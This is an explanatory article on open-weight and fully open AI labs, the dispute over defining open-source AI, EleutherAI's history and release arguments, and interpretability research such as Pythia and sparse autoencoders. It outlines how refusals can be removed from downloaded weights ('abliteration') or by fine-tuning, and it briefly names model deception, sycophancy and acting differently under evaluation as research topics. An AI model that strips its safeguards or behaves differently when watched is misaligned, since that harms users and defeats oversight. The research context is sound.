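# Open-source and open-weight AI labs: their part in alignment research and the debate over releasing models

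## What open AI labs release, and which labs do it

An open AI lab trains models and publishes them so that outsiders can run, examine and change them. Most of these labs build language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make those chatbots, keep their leading models on computers they control and sell access. Open labs give up that control, some to support research and some because wide use of their models suits their business.

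Open development of large language models arguably began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a chat server for people who wanted to rebuild OpenAI's GPT-3 in public. Universities, a philanthropist's research institute, governments and large companies have since published their own models. This gave safety researchers models whose internals they could examine. Governments and rival labs also began to argue over whether anyone should publish strong models, since a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Both the research and the debate depend on what a lab releases, and labs that call themselves open release very different things.

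### How a language model is made

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The result depends on numbers called weights, which start out random. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and compares its prediction at each token with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token a probability p, the error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. The training code adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next batch of text. The model picks up facts and grammar through trillions of these comparisons, without anyone entering them by hand.

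Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, partly so they can resume after a crash. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and a series of checkpoints records how the model changed.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a trained model's behaviour, turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations, and then often on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a judgement of which is better. Many of a model's safeguards (measures meant to stop it from helping with serious harm) also come from this stage, chiefly its refusal of certain requests. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs, so anyone who has the weights can afford to fine-tune the model again and change its behaviour however they like.

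Each stage produces things that a lab could publish. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, preference data and test questions. The code includes the programs that clean the data and those that train, run and evaluate the model. The weights include the base model, the fine-tuned versions and intermediate checkpoints. Some labs also publish training logs, which record the error and the settings throughout the run. Documentation and a licence go with all of this, and the licence can forbid some uses of weights that a lab has put on the internet.

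### What each kind of release allows

Developers release most models in one of three ways. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if the developer keeps everything else private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and methods.

Anthropic's Claude is closed, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* compares the two and quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who likened an open-weight model to a helper "you just get to take home". Apertus, a Swiss public project, is fully open. Its makers, quoted in Falk's *What would it take for AI to be open?*, say they published source code, final and intermediate checkpoints,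 scripts that reproduce the training data, evaluation suites and a technical report.

| Can a user... | Closed (Claude) | Open-weight (Kimi K3) | Fully open (Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| send prompts and get answers? | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes | Yes |
| run it on their own computers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| use it out of the developer's sight? | No | Yes | Yes |
| fine-tune it? | Only where the developer sells that as a service | Yes | Yes |
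| get past its safeguards? | Only by finding prompts that slip through | Yes, by changing the weights | Yes, by changing the weights |
| record and alter its internal calculations? | No | Yes | Yes |
| search the text it trained on? | No | No | Yes, after rebuilding it with the scripts |
| compare checkpoints from across training? | No | Rarely | Yes |
| repeat the training with one thing changed? | No | No | Yes, for anyone who can pay for the computing |

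The qualification in the last cell is important because, as Basdevant and colleagues point out, openness does not lower the price of hardware. Complete instructions for training a large model are of limited use to a university department that cannot afford to follow them. Small models cost much less to retrain, so a good deal of research on training uses them.

### The fight over a definition

"Open source" had a settled meaning for ordinary software long before anyone applied it to AI. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the software definition, published a counterpart for AI on 28 October 2024, after BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) counted two years of work on it. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to supply three things:

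- the parameters, which means the weights and any similar settings;
- the complete code for processing the data, training the system and running it;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The dispute began over the requirement for "data information." Developers must describe all the training data, including any they cannot share, and list where others can find or buy the rest, but they need not release every dataset. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is somewhat stricter, requiring developers to share any data they can legally reshare. Journalists interpreted the result in opposite ways. BigDATAwire reported in its headline that the Initiative had stopped short of open data, while The Decoder reported that it required developers to disclose their training data.

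Volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI on existing models while they were drafting it. EleutherAI's Pythia passed, as did OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's older T5. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, restrictive licences or both. The initiative describes these results as part of the drafting process and does not certify models. Meta, whose Llama models were then among the best-known available for download, immediately rejected the definition, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024).

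The Open Source Initiative argues, on legal and practical grounds, that developers should not have to release the training data itself. A hospital can train a model on patient records that it is not allowed to share. Laws that permit training on copyrighted text often restrict redistributing it, and material in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The Initiative argues that if only models trained on fully shareable data counted as open source, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche. On the practical side, its volunteers judged that the training and data-processing code is more useful than the data to someone who wants to modify a system.

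Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, replied from the software-freedom side that without the training sets, the public cannot reproduce the scientific process that produced the model. He criticised the Initiative for deciding that a definition no existing system could meet was pointless, and so fitting its standard to a handful of systems from 2024. Kühn does not claim to know the right definition. He thinks a good answer may take a decade, and wanted the Initiative to publish recommendations in the meantime. The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) took a firmer view, that training data should carry the same four freedoms as the software. But FOSS Force (2025) reported that the Foundation would call a model built on private medical data nonfree and still consider its use ethically excusable for a job vital to society, provided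 that the software is free and users can retrain the model. The Initiative and the Foundation therefore disagree more about what to call such a model than about whether a hospital may use it.

Other critics thought the Initiative had asked for too much. The OSPO Alliance's (2025) summary of the debate included the complaint that people had already built thousands of Llama variants with new capabilities without Meta's training or data-processing code. This is good evidence that people can modify a model without that code, but little evidence about whether they can study it. In ordinary software, people use the source code for both purposes, so a test based on modification worked well. Modifying a language model and studying it can require different materials. A company that wants a model to draft better Italian contracts needs the weights and some Italian contracts, while a researcher who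 wants to know whether a model learned to deceive people from its pretraining text needs that text. The Initiative itself grants that training data matters for study, and for that purpose the critics who thought it asked for too little have the stronger argument.

No one has settled the matter since. In April 2025, a developer of Debian, a free operating system, proposed keeping models without their original training data out of its main archive (*General Resolution*, 2025). Eight colleagues seconded the proposal, but he later withdrew it. In 2026, the Free Software Foundation was still asking for "complete training inputs", according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses Are Unethical and Nonfree*.

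### Openness as a matter of degree

In February 2024 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners to work out what "open" should mean for AI. The work led to François and colleagues' *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, which deliberately gives no list of requirements for openness. A co-author explains in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* that a system can have open weights but closed data, or open code but hardly any documentation, and that the framework provides terms for each mixture. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) take a similar approach in a law-review article on "differential openness". They place each component on its own spectrum and ask which policy goals openness serves or undermines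 at each point.

The article's other main claim, as Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) summarises it, is that nobody can judge how safe an AI system is from the model alone, because moderation filters, the setting in which people use it and the rules around it all affect the risk. This is plainly right for a chatbot that a company runs. It is less useful for a downloaded model, since whoever downloads it decides whether to use any filter.

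A scale and a threshold can coexist, and people from the Open Source Initiative worked on the scale. But a scale with no threshold is weak because any company can be placed somewhere on it. Meta replied to the Initiative's definition by saying that large models call for a "spectrum of openness". The Decoder noted the suspicion that Meta wanted the lighter treatment the EU's AI Act gives to open-source models. For most purposes it is safer to ask which components a lab has published, and under what licence, than whether the lab is open.

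### The labs

Labs that aim to release fully open models are mostly non-profit or public, and can reasonably be called open-science labs. EleutherAI began as a volunteer collective and became a non-profit institute in early 2023. It has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It published its Pythia models with their checkpoints and the order of their training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is an endowed institute in Seattle set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It releases its Olmo models with their training data and code.

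Public money pays for several others. In 2021 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, convened BigScience, a temporary collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. BigScience trained a multilingual model, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer and released it under a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. The Open Source Initiative thought BLOOM would probably meet its definition of open-source AI under different terms, and the Free Software Foundation objects on principle to licences that restrict use in this way. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre built Apertus. In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) runs an Institute of Foundation Models, whose K2 models are fully open, like Amber and CrystalCoder.

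Open-weight companies publish their models' weights but usually withhold their data or full methods. Meta is known in this field for Llama, and the French company Mistral for models such as Mixtral. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot release very capable models for download. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, so it benefits when the use of models spreads, and it tends to publish more of its training data than the others. OpenAI and Google sell closed models but also offer open-weight ones, so there is no sharp line between open-weight and closed companies.

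### Alignment research, and who does it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some of it requires only a chat window. For example, a researcher can ask a closed model a thousand questions and count how often it flatters the user. But the researcher can't tell from the count why the model does this, or whether a change in training would stop it.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which it passes to the next layer. A researcher who has the model's weights can record those numbers for a few hundred prompts that the model refuses and a few hundred that it answers, and look for a pattern that separates the groups. Such a pattern shows only a correlation, so the researcher then suppresses it, runs the model again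 and checks whether it stops refusing. An outsider using a developer's ordinary service can neither record the numbers nor suppress the pattern, because the service returns text rather than the model's internal numbers. People also use this method to remove a model's refusals, a practice known as abliteration. CBS News found more than 8,000 listings for "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

Testing a change in training also requires weights, because researchers have to train the model further and compare it with the original. Tracing a behaviour to its origin requires checkpoints as well, to see when it appeared, and training data, to see what the model had just trained on. Researchers inside closed labs have all of this for their own models, and a closed lab can give access to outsiders it chooses, but other researchers depend on what labs publish.

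Among the open-science labs, only EleutherAI makes alignment a central purpose. The first aim in its mission is to advance research on the interpretability and alignment of open models. Its staff study deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and evaluation awareness, in which a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. They also work on safeguards that survive when someone downloads a model and trains it further, and on what they call interpretability over time, the study of how behaviour and internal structure emerge during training. Ai2 does some safety work but mostly builds models and studies how they learn, and the same is broadly true of MBZUAI and the Swiss project. These three help alignment researchers mainly by giving them material to work on.

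Open-weight companies mostly do the alignment work their products need. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that most models, open and closed, go through some safety training to steer them away from subjects such as weapons and drugs. This training teaches a model to refuse but doesn't explain why it behaves as it does. Outside researchers have done much of the work on that question using the companies' published weights, usually without the training data they would need to trace a finding to its cause.

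## 2020 to 2022: EleutherAI rebuilds GPT-3 in public

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, quotes OpenAI's admission that the decision was an experiment and might be wrong. The post made a case for release, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI against an earlier article that had asked for the weights. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending in November 2019 with the full model of 1.5 billion weights.

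GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, and OpenAI published none of them. Users could reach it only through OpenAI's service or, as The Decoder reported, through Microsoft. Stella Biderman, who later led EleutherAI, told the US Senate that its founders expected models like GPT-3 to be the future of AI and thought that withholding them hindered research into their capabilities, failures and biases.

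### The server and the Pile

In 2019 Connor Leahy trained his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, persuaded him that this would set a bad precedent. He came out of the project with free access to Google's AI chips. In July 2020 he half-jokingly suggested on a Discord chat server that the chips could be used for something larger, and Leo Gao took him seriously. They set up their own server, first called LibreAI. EleutherAI recalls that nobody expected to get very far, but that it was the height of a pandemic and they had nothing better to do. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to the paper *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022).

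EleutherAI needed text to train on, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, contained a lot of junk, so EleutherAI spent months assembling the Pile, 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, and published it around the start of 2021. The Pile includes web pages, medical and physics papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, European parliamentary debates, film subtitles, emails from the failed energy company Enron, and books. Some of the books came from a pirate library, which later led to copyright trouble.

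### From GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI trained three generations of models on the Pile. OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes but didn't confirm how many weights each had, so the comparisons below rely on Gao's estimates of 6.7 billion for Curie and 175 billion for DaVinci, the largest.

| Model | Weights published | Number of weights | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | The larger one is about 1/65 the size of DaVinci |
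| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Performs similarly to Curie |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Between Curie and DaVinci on language tests |

EleutherAI held back the finished GPT-Neo models for months because it regarded them as practice and doubted that anyone would want them. Once released, they were downloaded more than 100,000 times. A global shortage of graphics chips (GPUs) had delayed the larger project, so Ben Wang used the idle Google chips to train GPT-J in the meantime.

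The cloud company CoreWeave donated the use of 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs to train GPT-NeoX-20B. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, report 150,000 training steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 470 billion tokens in total. EleutherAI had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, but the model's error on text it had not seen was still falling, so they continued into a second pass. They also left the training log open to the public without telling anyone, to see who would notice. As far as EleutherAI could tell, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan was the first to find it.

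The finished model did better than expected for its size in some subjects and about as expected in others. It beat FairSeq 13B, a public model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on 22 of 32 tests, lost on four and roughly tied on six. It was strongest in arithmetic and scientific knowledge, probably because the Pile contains a lot of both. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised its average score by 0.06, compared with 0.02 for FairSeq 13B. Black and colleagues could not afford to run the same five-example tests on GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for each use.

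In the February 2022 draft of the paper *GPT NeoX 20B*, the model's language scores lie about where a straight line between GPT-3's Curie and DaVinci versions would put them, so The Decoder was too generous in reporting that it came close to the largest GPT-3. Small differences in method can also outweigh the differences between models in this kind of comparison. On one multiple-choice test, EleutherAI found that scoring the text of each answer, instead of its letter, raised results by about as much as going from a 6.7-billion-weight model to a 175-billion-weight one. Still, EleutherAI had built a model that researchers could use in place of GPT-3's smaller versions, though it never trained one of GPT-3's full size.

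### The safety argument for release

Many of the people involved thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they had to explain why they were giving their models away. They did so in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, written by mid-2021, and again in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Their case holds only if others would build large models anyway, safety researchers outside the big companies needed access to one, and publishing it would add little misuse.

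EleutherAI believed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that a simple design worked if it was made big enough. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months over imitators. By the time EleutherAI published its post, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Huawei, Naver and a Beijing institute had all announced large models. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers could build one in their spare time on donated computers, almost anyone could.

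The prediction that others would build such models was right. By the end of 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen from the largest public language model to a three-way tie for sixth, and the largest matched GPT-3 in size. But a company that builds a model need not publish it, and most of those on EleutherAI's list had not. In 2021 a government could probably have obtained something like GPT-3 without EleutherAI's help, but a lone spammer would have had to use a paid service, which could cut him off. The point about volunteers is also weaker than it seems, because these volunteers had 96 high-end GPUs for about eleven weeks of training, spent more than a year on the project, and finished with a model a ninth the size of GPT-3.

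EleutherAI's argument that the technology was coming anyway is also in some tension with its taking credit for public access to it. In 2023 it wrote that it could turn to other research "thanks to those efforts", meaning its own releases. If those releases helped make publishing weights normal, EleutherAI deserves more of the credit for the research that followed and bears more of the responsibility for the misuse.

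The claim about safety researchers is the best supported of the three, since interpretability depends on having a model's weights. *GPT-NeoX-20B* added that some abilities appear only in larger models, and that the companies with such models employed far fewer people on alignment than on making AI more capable. Some research already depended on public weights, including a method for finding and editing individual facts inside a model. Public data helped as well. Black and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-J did better at sums that appeared more often in the Pile, which suggests that it had partly memorised them. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether this was true of GPT-3, because its training data was private.

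It is less clear how large the model had to be. The February draft lists three works as using EleutherAI's earlier models for alignment research. One of them, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, shows how a model's guess develops from layer to layer, but it used GPT-2 and came out before EleutherAI had released any models. The April version more accurately credits public models in general. EleutherAI also offered GPT-NeoX-20B's checkpoints to anyone who asked, and about a year later it had received "zero serious requests". Running even the finished model took two top-end gaming GPUs, and fine-tuning it took much more. In December 2022 EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of mostly far smaller models designed for studying training, and two papers cited it within a week. Outsiders did need open models, but many could use small ones, and the founders had overestimated the importance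 of size.

EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the damage from misuse, and that these actors could afford to train their own models. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and noted that troll farms were already cheap. The Gradient had doubted the Photoshop comparison during the argument over GPT-2. Black and colleagues also objected that the people who wanted to keep these models from the public still planned to use them themselves, and that companies and governments were more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm.

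The percentages are guesses, and EleutherAI offered no data for them. They also leave out people with little money and modest aims, and such people did use EleutherAI's models. In mid-2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board and had bots post there thousands of times. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool sold to criminals for writing scam emails and apparently built on GPT-J. Neither case shows enough harm to outweigh several years of research, and both users could soon have found another model. The claim therefore looks roughly right for models this weak. Black and colleagues did not extend it further, writing that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

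### Did open replication speed up AI?

The safety community's most serious objection was that a model that helps alignment researchers also helps everyone else building AI. If alignment has to be solved before dangerous systems arrive, a release that brings those systems a month closer is worthwhile only if it saves alignment researchers more than a month.

The founders accepted that this was a downside. In *GPT NeoX 20B* they wrote that alignment lagged far behind and seemed unlikely to catch up at current rates. But they saw no way to stop the rest of the field, so they favoured work that would advance alignment more than capabilities. They expected their model to do little for capabilities because the leading labs already had better ones. They also thought the most useful discovery had been that scaling worked at all, and that many teams could do the engineering.

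The founders' reply has held up well for the leading labs. ChatGPT, which set off the commercial rush in late 2022, came from OpenAI's own models, and it is hard to see how GPT-NeoX-20B could have sped it up. The reply is weaker for less advanced developers. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile, as its developers confirmed privately to Black and colleagues. Its largest version was about the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI's data therefore helped a commercial developer build a much bigger model than any EleutherAI had made, and the founders had addressed only the model in their reply. Businesses also gained from the weights. CoreWeave and a partner were offering GPT-NeoX-20B through a hosted service a week before researchers could download it.

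The claim that engineering was easy to come by also conflicts with another passage in the same draft, which describes much of large-model training as "effectively a folk art" that only staff at a few private companies could learn. EleutherAI taught that art to others by publishing its code, its settings and an account of its mistakes, which was good for both science and competitors. But its software built on tools that Nvidia and Microsoft had already released, which limits how much it could have added. EleutherAI most likely helped smaller developers modestly and made little difference to the leaders.

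### How alignment took over, and the founders left

EleutherAI's own accounts differ on how much safety mattered at the start. In July 2021 it wrote that safety research had always been a primary motivation. In a later account of its alignment work, it recalls that many core members thought alignment important but mostly discussed it in a single channel while they worked on other things. The group's output fits the later account better. In its first year it made a dataset, training software, several language models and a lot of computer-generated art, and it counted one forum post as its first contribution to the alignment community.

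The single channel on the subject became several, and members started reading groups, including one on interpretability that invited authors to present their papers. Some members won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when its answers might be misleading. In 2022, Phang and colleagues described EleutherAI as one of the few open labs deeply involved in AI safety.

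By then the people who cared most about alignment were leaving to work on it full-time. Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March 2022, and Gao joined OpenAI to continue his alignment work. EleutherAI attributes Conjecture's founding partly to the limits of a volunteer group, in which nobody could make people do boring but necessary work without paying them. All three founders of the best-known open AI collective now did alignment research at less open organisations, and Conjecture had a formal policy of secrecy. EleutherAI went quiet for several months, until Biderman reorganised it as a non-profit with Leahy on its board.

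Leahy has since become a prominent campaigner on the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signing it need not mean he had rejected EleutherAI's work, since a person can consistently support the release of GPT-J and want labs stopped from building its distant successors. EleutherAI had itself set a limit in its 2021 post, writing that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, say a quadrillion weights, because no one could know what such a system might do. It did not specify at what size, between GPT-J's six billion weights and a quadrillion, it would stop releasing models.

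### BLOOM and a licence with conditions

In July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a model that could write in dozens of languages. It had 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. EleutherAI had spent a year waiting for scarce GPUs, and its models were still far smaller. BigScience had a thousand researchers and the use of a public supercomputer, so BLOOM was good evidence that public money could train models too large for volunteers to train on their own. Biderman and other EleutherAI members also worked on BigScience.

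Anyone could join EleutherAI's server and watch its work, whereas BigScience used an invitation-only workspace. Phang and colleagues saw little or no interest in technical alignment or extinction risk at BigScience, though they were comparing a rival with their own group, EleutherAI. BigScience paid more attention to the immediate harm people might do with its model, BLOOM, and wrote its concerns into the licence, while EleutherAI let people use its models for almost anything. BLOOM's Responsible AI Licence forbids uses that include giving medical advice and passing off machine-written text as human, and anyone who shares a modified copy must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

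A licence like this can influence people who have something to lose. A hospital's lawyers will read it before the hospital builds a product on BLOOM, and a company that breaks the terms risks a lawsuit. The licence also gives sites that host models a clear reason to take down versions modified for a forbidden purpose. It probably helps most where a use is legal but unwise, because a fraudster is already breaking the law and is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

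BLOOM's licence cannot physically prevent misuse. BigScience cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded, so it will probably never learn of someone privately using BLOOM to write fake reviews. If a breach comes to light, somebody has to identify the user, find a court with authority over them and pay for the case, which would be difficult for a temporary research collaboration. Whether copyright protects a model's weights is also unsettled. Where it does not, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, and not someone who got a copy from a stranger.

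## 2023 onward: alignment research that needs open models

EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers outside the big companies could not otherwise get one. By early 2023 these researchers could choose among several, including BLOOM and Meta's OPT, whose largest versions were almost nine times the size of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. When EleutherAI became a non-profit that year, it turned to the research it had wanted the models for, on interpretability, alignment and how models learn. It could also do more research, because over twenty regular contributors now worked on it full-time. Most of them had previously done it alongside another job.

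EleutherAI kept training models, but less often. Biderman, posting on Reddit as StellaAthena, wrote that EleutherAI no longer thought training large models was the best way to reach its goals. Her colleague Eric Hallahan added that it would still train its own models when there was a clear research case.

EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* describes alignment as a young field in which a proposed strategy often loses its appeal after someone finds a counterexample. EleutherAI's leaders did not want to stake the institute on one such strategy, so they looked for projects that others neglected or were less equipped to do, and that they did not expect to increase the risk of catastrophe on balance. Interpretability suited the institute because machine-learning researchers could take it up easily and EleutherAI already knew how to work with large models.

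Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for studying training as well as the finished model. They complain that developers let a model learn unwanted behavior and then patch it, as a film crew might "fix it in post". When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but left the bias in the model. They accept that such patches are often necessary for now, but want a science that would let developers predict a bias before training, correct it during training and eventually design it out.

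Studying only a finished model can mislead researchers. Some once hoped that neurons that respond to a single category would make models easy to understand. Others then found that these neurons harmed the model's performance, and a later study found that they were left over from an early phase of training. Researchers needed copies of the model from that phase to discover this.

### The Pythia models

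*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models that EleutherAI trained for research on how models change with training and size. Copies of the models are available. The company Stability AI paid for the computers used to train them.

| Feature | What EleutherAI published |
|---|---|
| Sizes | Eight: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion weights |
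| Data | Two models of each size, one trained on the Pile and one on the Pile with near-duplicates removed |
| Order | The same text in the same order for every size |
| Length of training | 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens |
| Checkpoints | 154 per model: before training, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps |

The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes fastest at the start. All the models see the training text in the same order, which makes it easier to compare sizes. If a large model knows a fact at step 50,000 and a small one does not, the difference cannot be that only the large one had reached the relevant text, because both have seen the same text by that step.

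Removing near-duplicates left 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on the deduplicated text went through it about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues expected these models to do better, since other researchers had found that repeated text hurts a model, but saw no clear benefit.

Earlier model families offered much less for studying training. *Pythia* reports that BLOOM came with eight checkpoints per model, OPT with two and GPT-2 with one. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo family had at least 30, but its models were not all trained on the same data in the same order. For Pythia, EleutherAI prioritized consistency over performance, using one design at every size even where it expected the design to hurt the smaller models. They still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

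### Following one passage through training

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the 12-billion-parameter model learned from one paragraph of a court opinion. EleutherAI published a tool that rebuilds the exact batches of text used in training, so she can search them. She finds the paragraph in the batch for step 71,400, by which point the model had been trained on about 150 billion tokens. The nearest checkpoints are from steps 71,000 and 72,000.

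She gives both copies of the model the first 32 tokens of the paragraph and records the probability each assigns to the tokens that actually follow. If the typical probability rises from 1/20 at step 71,000 to 1/4 at step 72,000, the error per token, −log p, falls from 3.0 to 1.4.

The paragraph may not have caused all of this improvement, because the model trained on about two billion other tokens between the two checkpoints. She repeats the test on similar paragraphs that the model would not be trained on until after step 72,000. If their error falls only from 3.0 to 2.9, general learning explains about 0.1 of the drop. The remaining 1.5 probably comes from her paragraph, or from very similar text in the same stretch of training data.

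To settle the matter, she can resume training from step 71,000 twice, once with the paragraph and once without it, and compare the results at step 72,000. Later checkpoints show how quickly the model forgets. With an ordinary open-weight model, she could only prompt the finished version. Tools such as Ai2's OLMoTrace can find text in a model's training data that matches its output, but a match alone does not show that the text caused the output.

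### What Pythia's own experiments found

*Pythia* includes three experiments that no earlier family of models would have allowed. In the one on gender bias, Biderman and colleagues took models of four sizes from a point 7% before the end of training and resumed training on the same text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also tried starting 21% before the end.

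Biderman and colleagues then used a test called WinoBias, which measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped pronoun for someone in a given occupation. The preference weakened in every model they retrained, and in the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, it reversed. Scores on a test of general language ability barely changed. A second bias test also showed less bias, but its results fluctuated during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or the test was the cause.

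This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training text cause some of the bias, because nothing else differed between the runs. It does not establish what mixture of text would make a model fair. Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out that matching the share of women in the training data to the share wanted in the output is not enough, and that research on gender bias has not yet built on the Pythia experiment.

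The word-frequency experiment followed up the finding that GPT-J did better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in the Pile. Biderman and colleagues asked the models trivia questions and arithmetic questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", and counted how often the relevant names and numbers had appeared in the text each checkpoint had read. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, a link between frequency and accuracy appeared after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training. The link was largely absent in smaller models, which rarely answered correctly however common the terms were. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most and least common numbers also widened during training.

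The third experiment tested whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it reads late in training. Biderman and colleagues expected this, because the model has had less time to absorb late text into its general knowledge. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. If order made no difference, the number of memorised passages in each batch would follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. The counts fitted that distribution very well, so the researchers concluded that order had little effect.

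According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, studies in 2024 and 2026 with better methods overturned this conclusion and confirmed the original expectation that models memorise more of the text they see later in training. According to Pythia's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, at least one other lab had verified all of the paper's results, but repeating an analysis can confirm its numbers without showing that it was sensitive enough to answer the question. Still, publishing the data order let other researchers find the mistake. The corrected finding also has a practical use, since a developer worried about a model memorising private text may have a reason to put that text early in training.

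### Reading a model's intermediate predictions

EleutherAI also studies how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist tried on GPT-2, applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. On a prompt about the capital of France, for example, it might show whether "Paris" emerges halfway through or only at the end.

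Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens often fails on other models. With the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-Neo, it produced nothing readable before layer 21. It can fail because layers can represent the same information in different ways, so a decoder made for the last layer may misread an earlier one. Their tuned lens adds a small translation step for each layer, which they train so that its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The resulting predictions were more accurate than the logit lens's, and the internal features that most affected them also tended to affect the model's real output. The second result is some evidence that the lens was detecting information the model uses, rather than information computed only by the translation step.

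### Sparse autoencoders

A lens shows which token a model is leaning towards but not the ideas behind its choice. Single neurons are a poor guide to those ideas because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. An autoencoder takes the list of numbers x from one layer and converts it into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises

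‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. If training goes well, each entry in f responds to something a person can name, such as legal language or text in French. A researcher can then turn the entry up or down and see how the model's behaviour changes.

EleutherAI's list of publications includes one of the early papers on using this method with language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers were applying the method to models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

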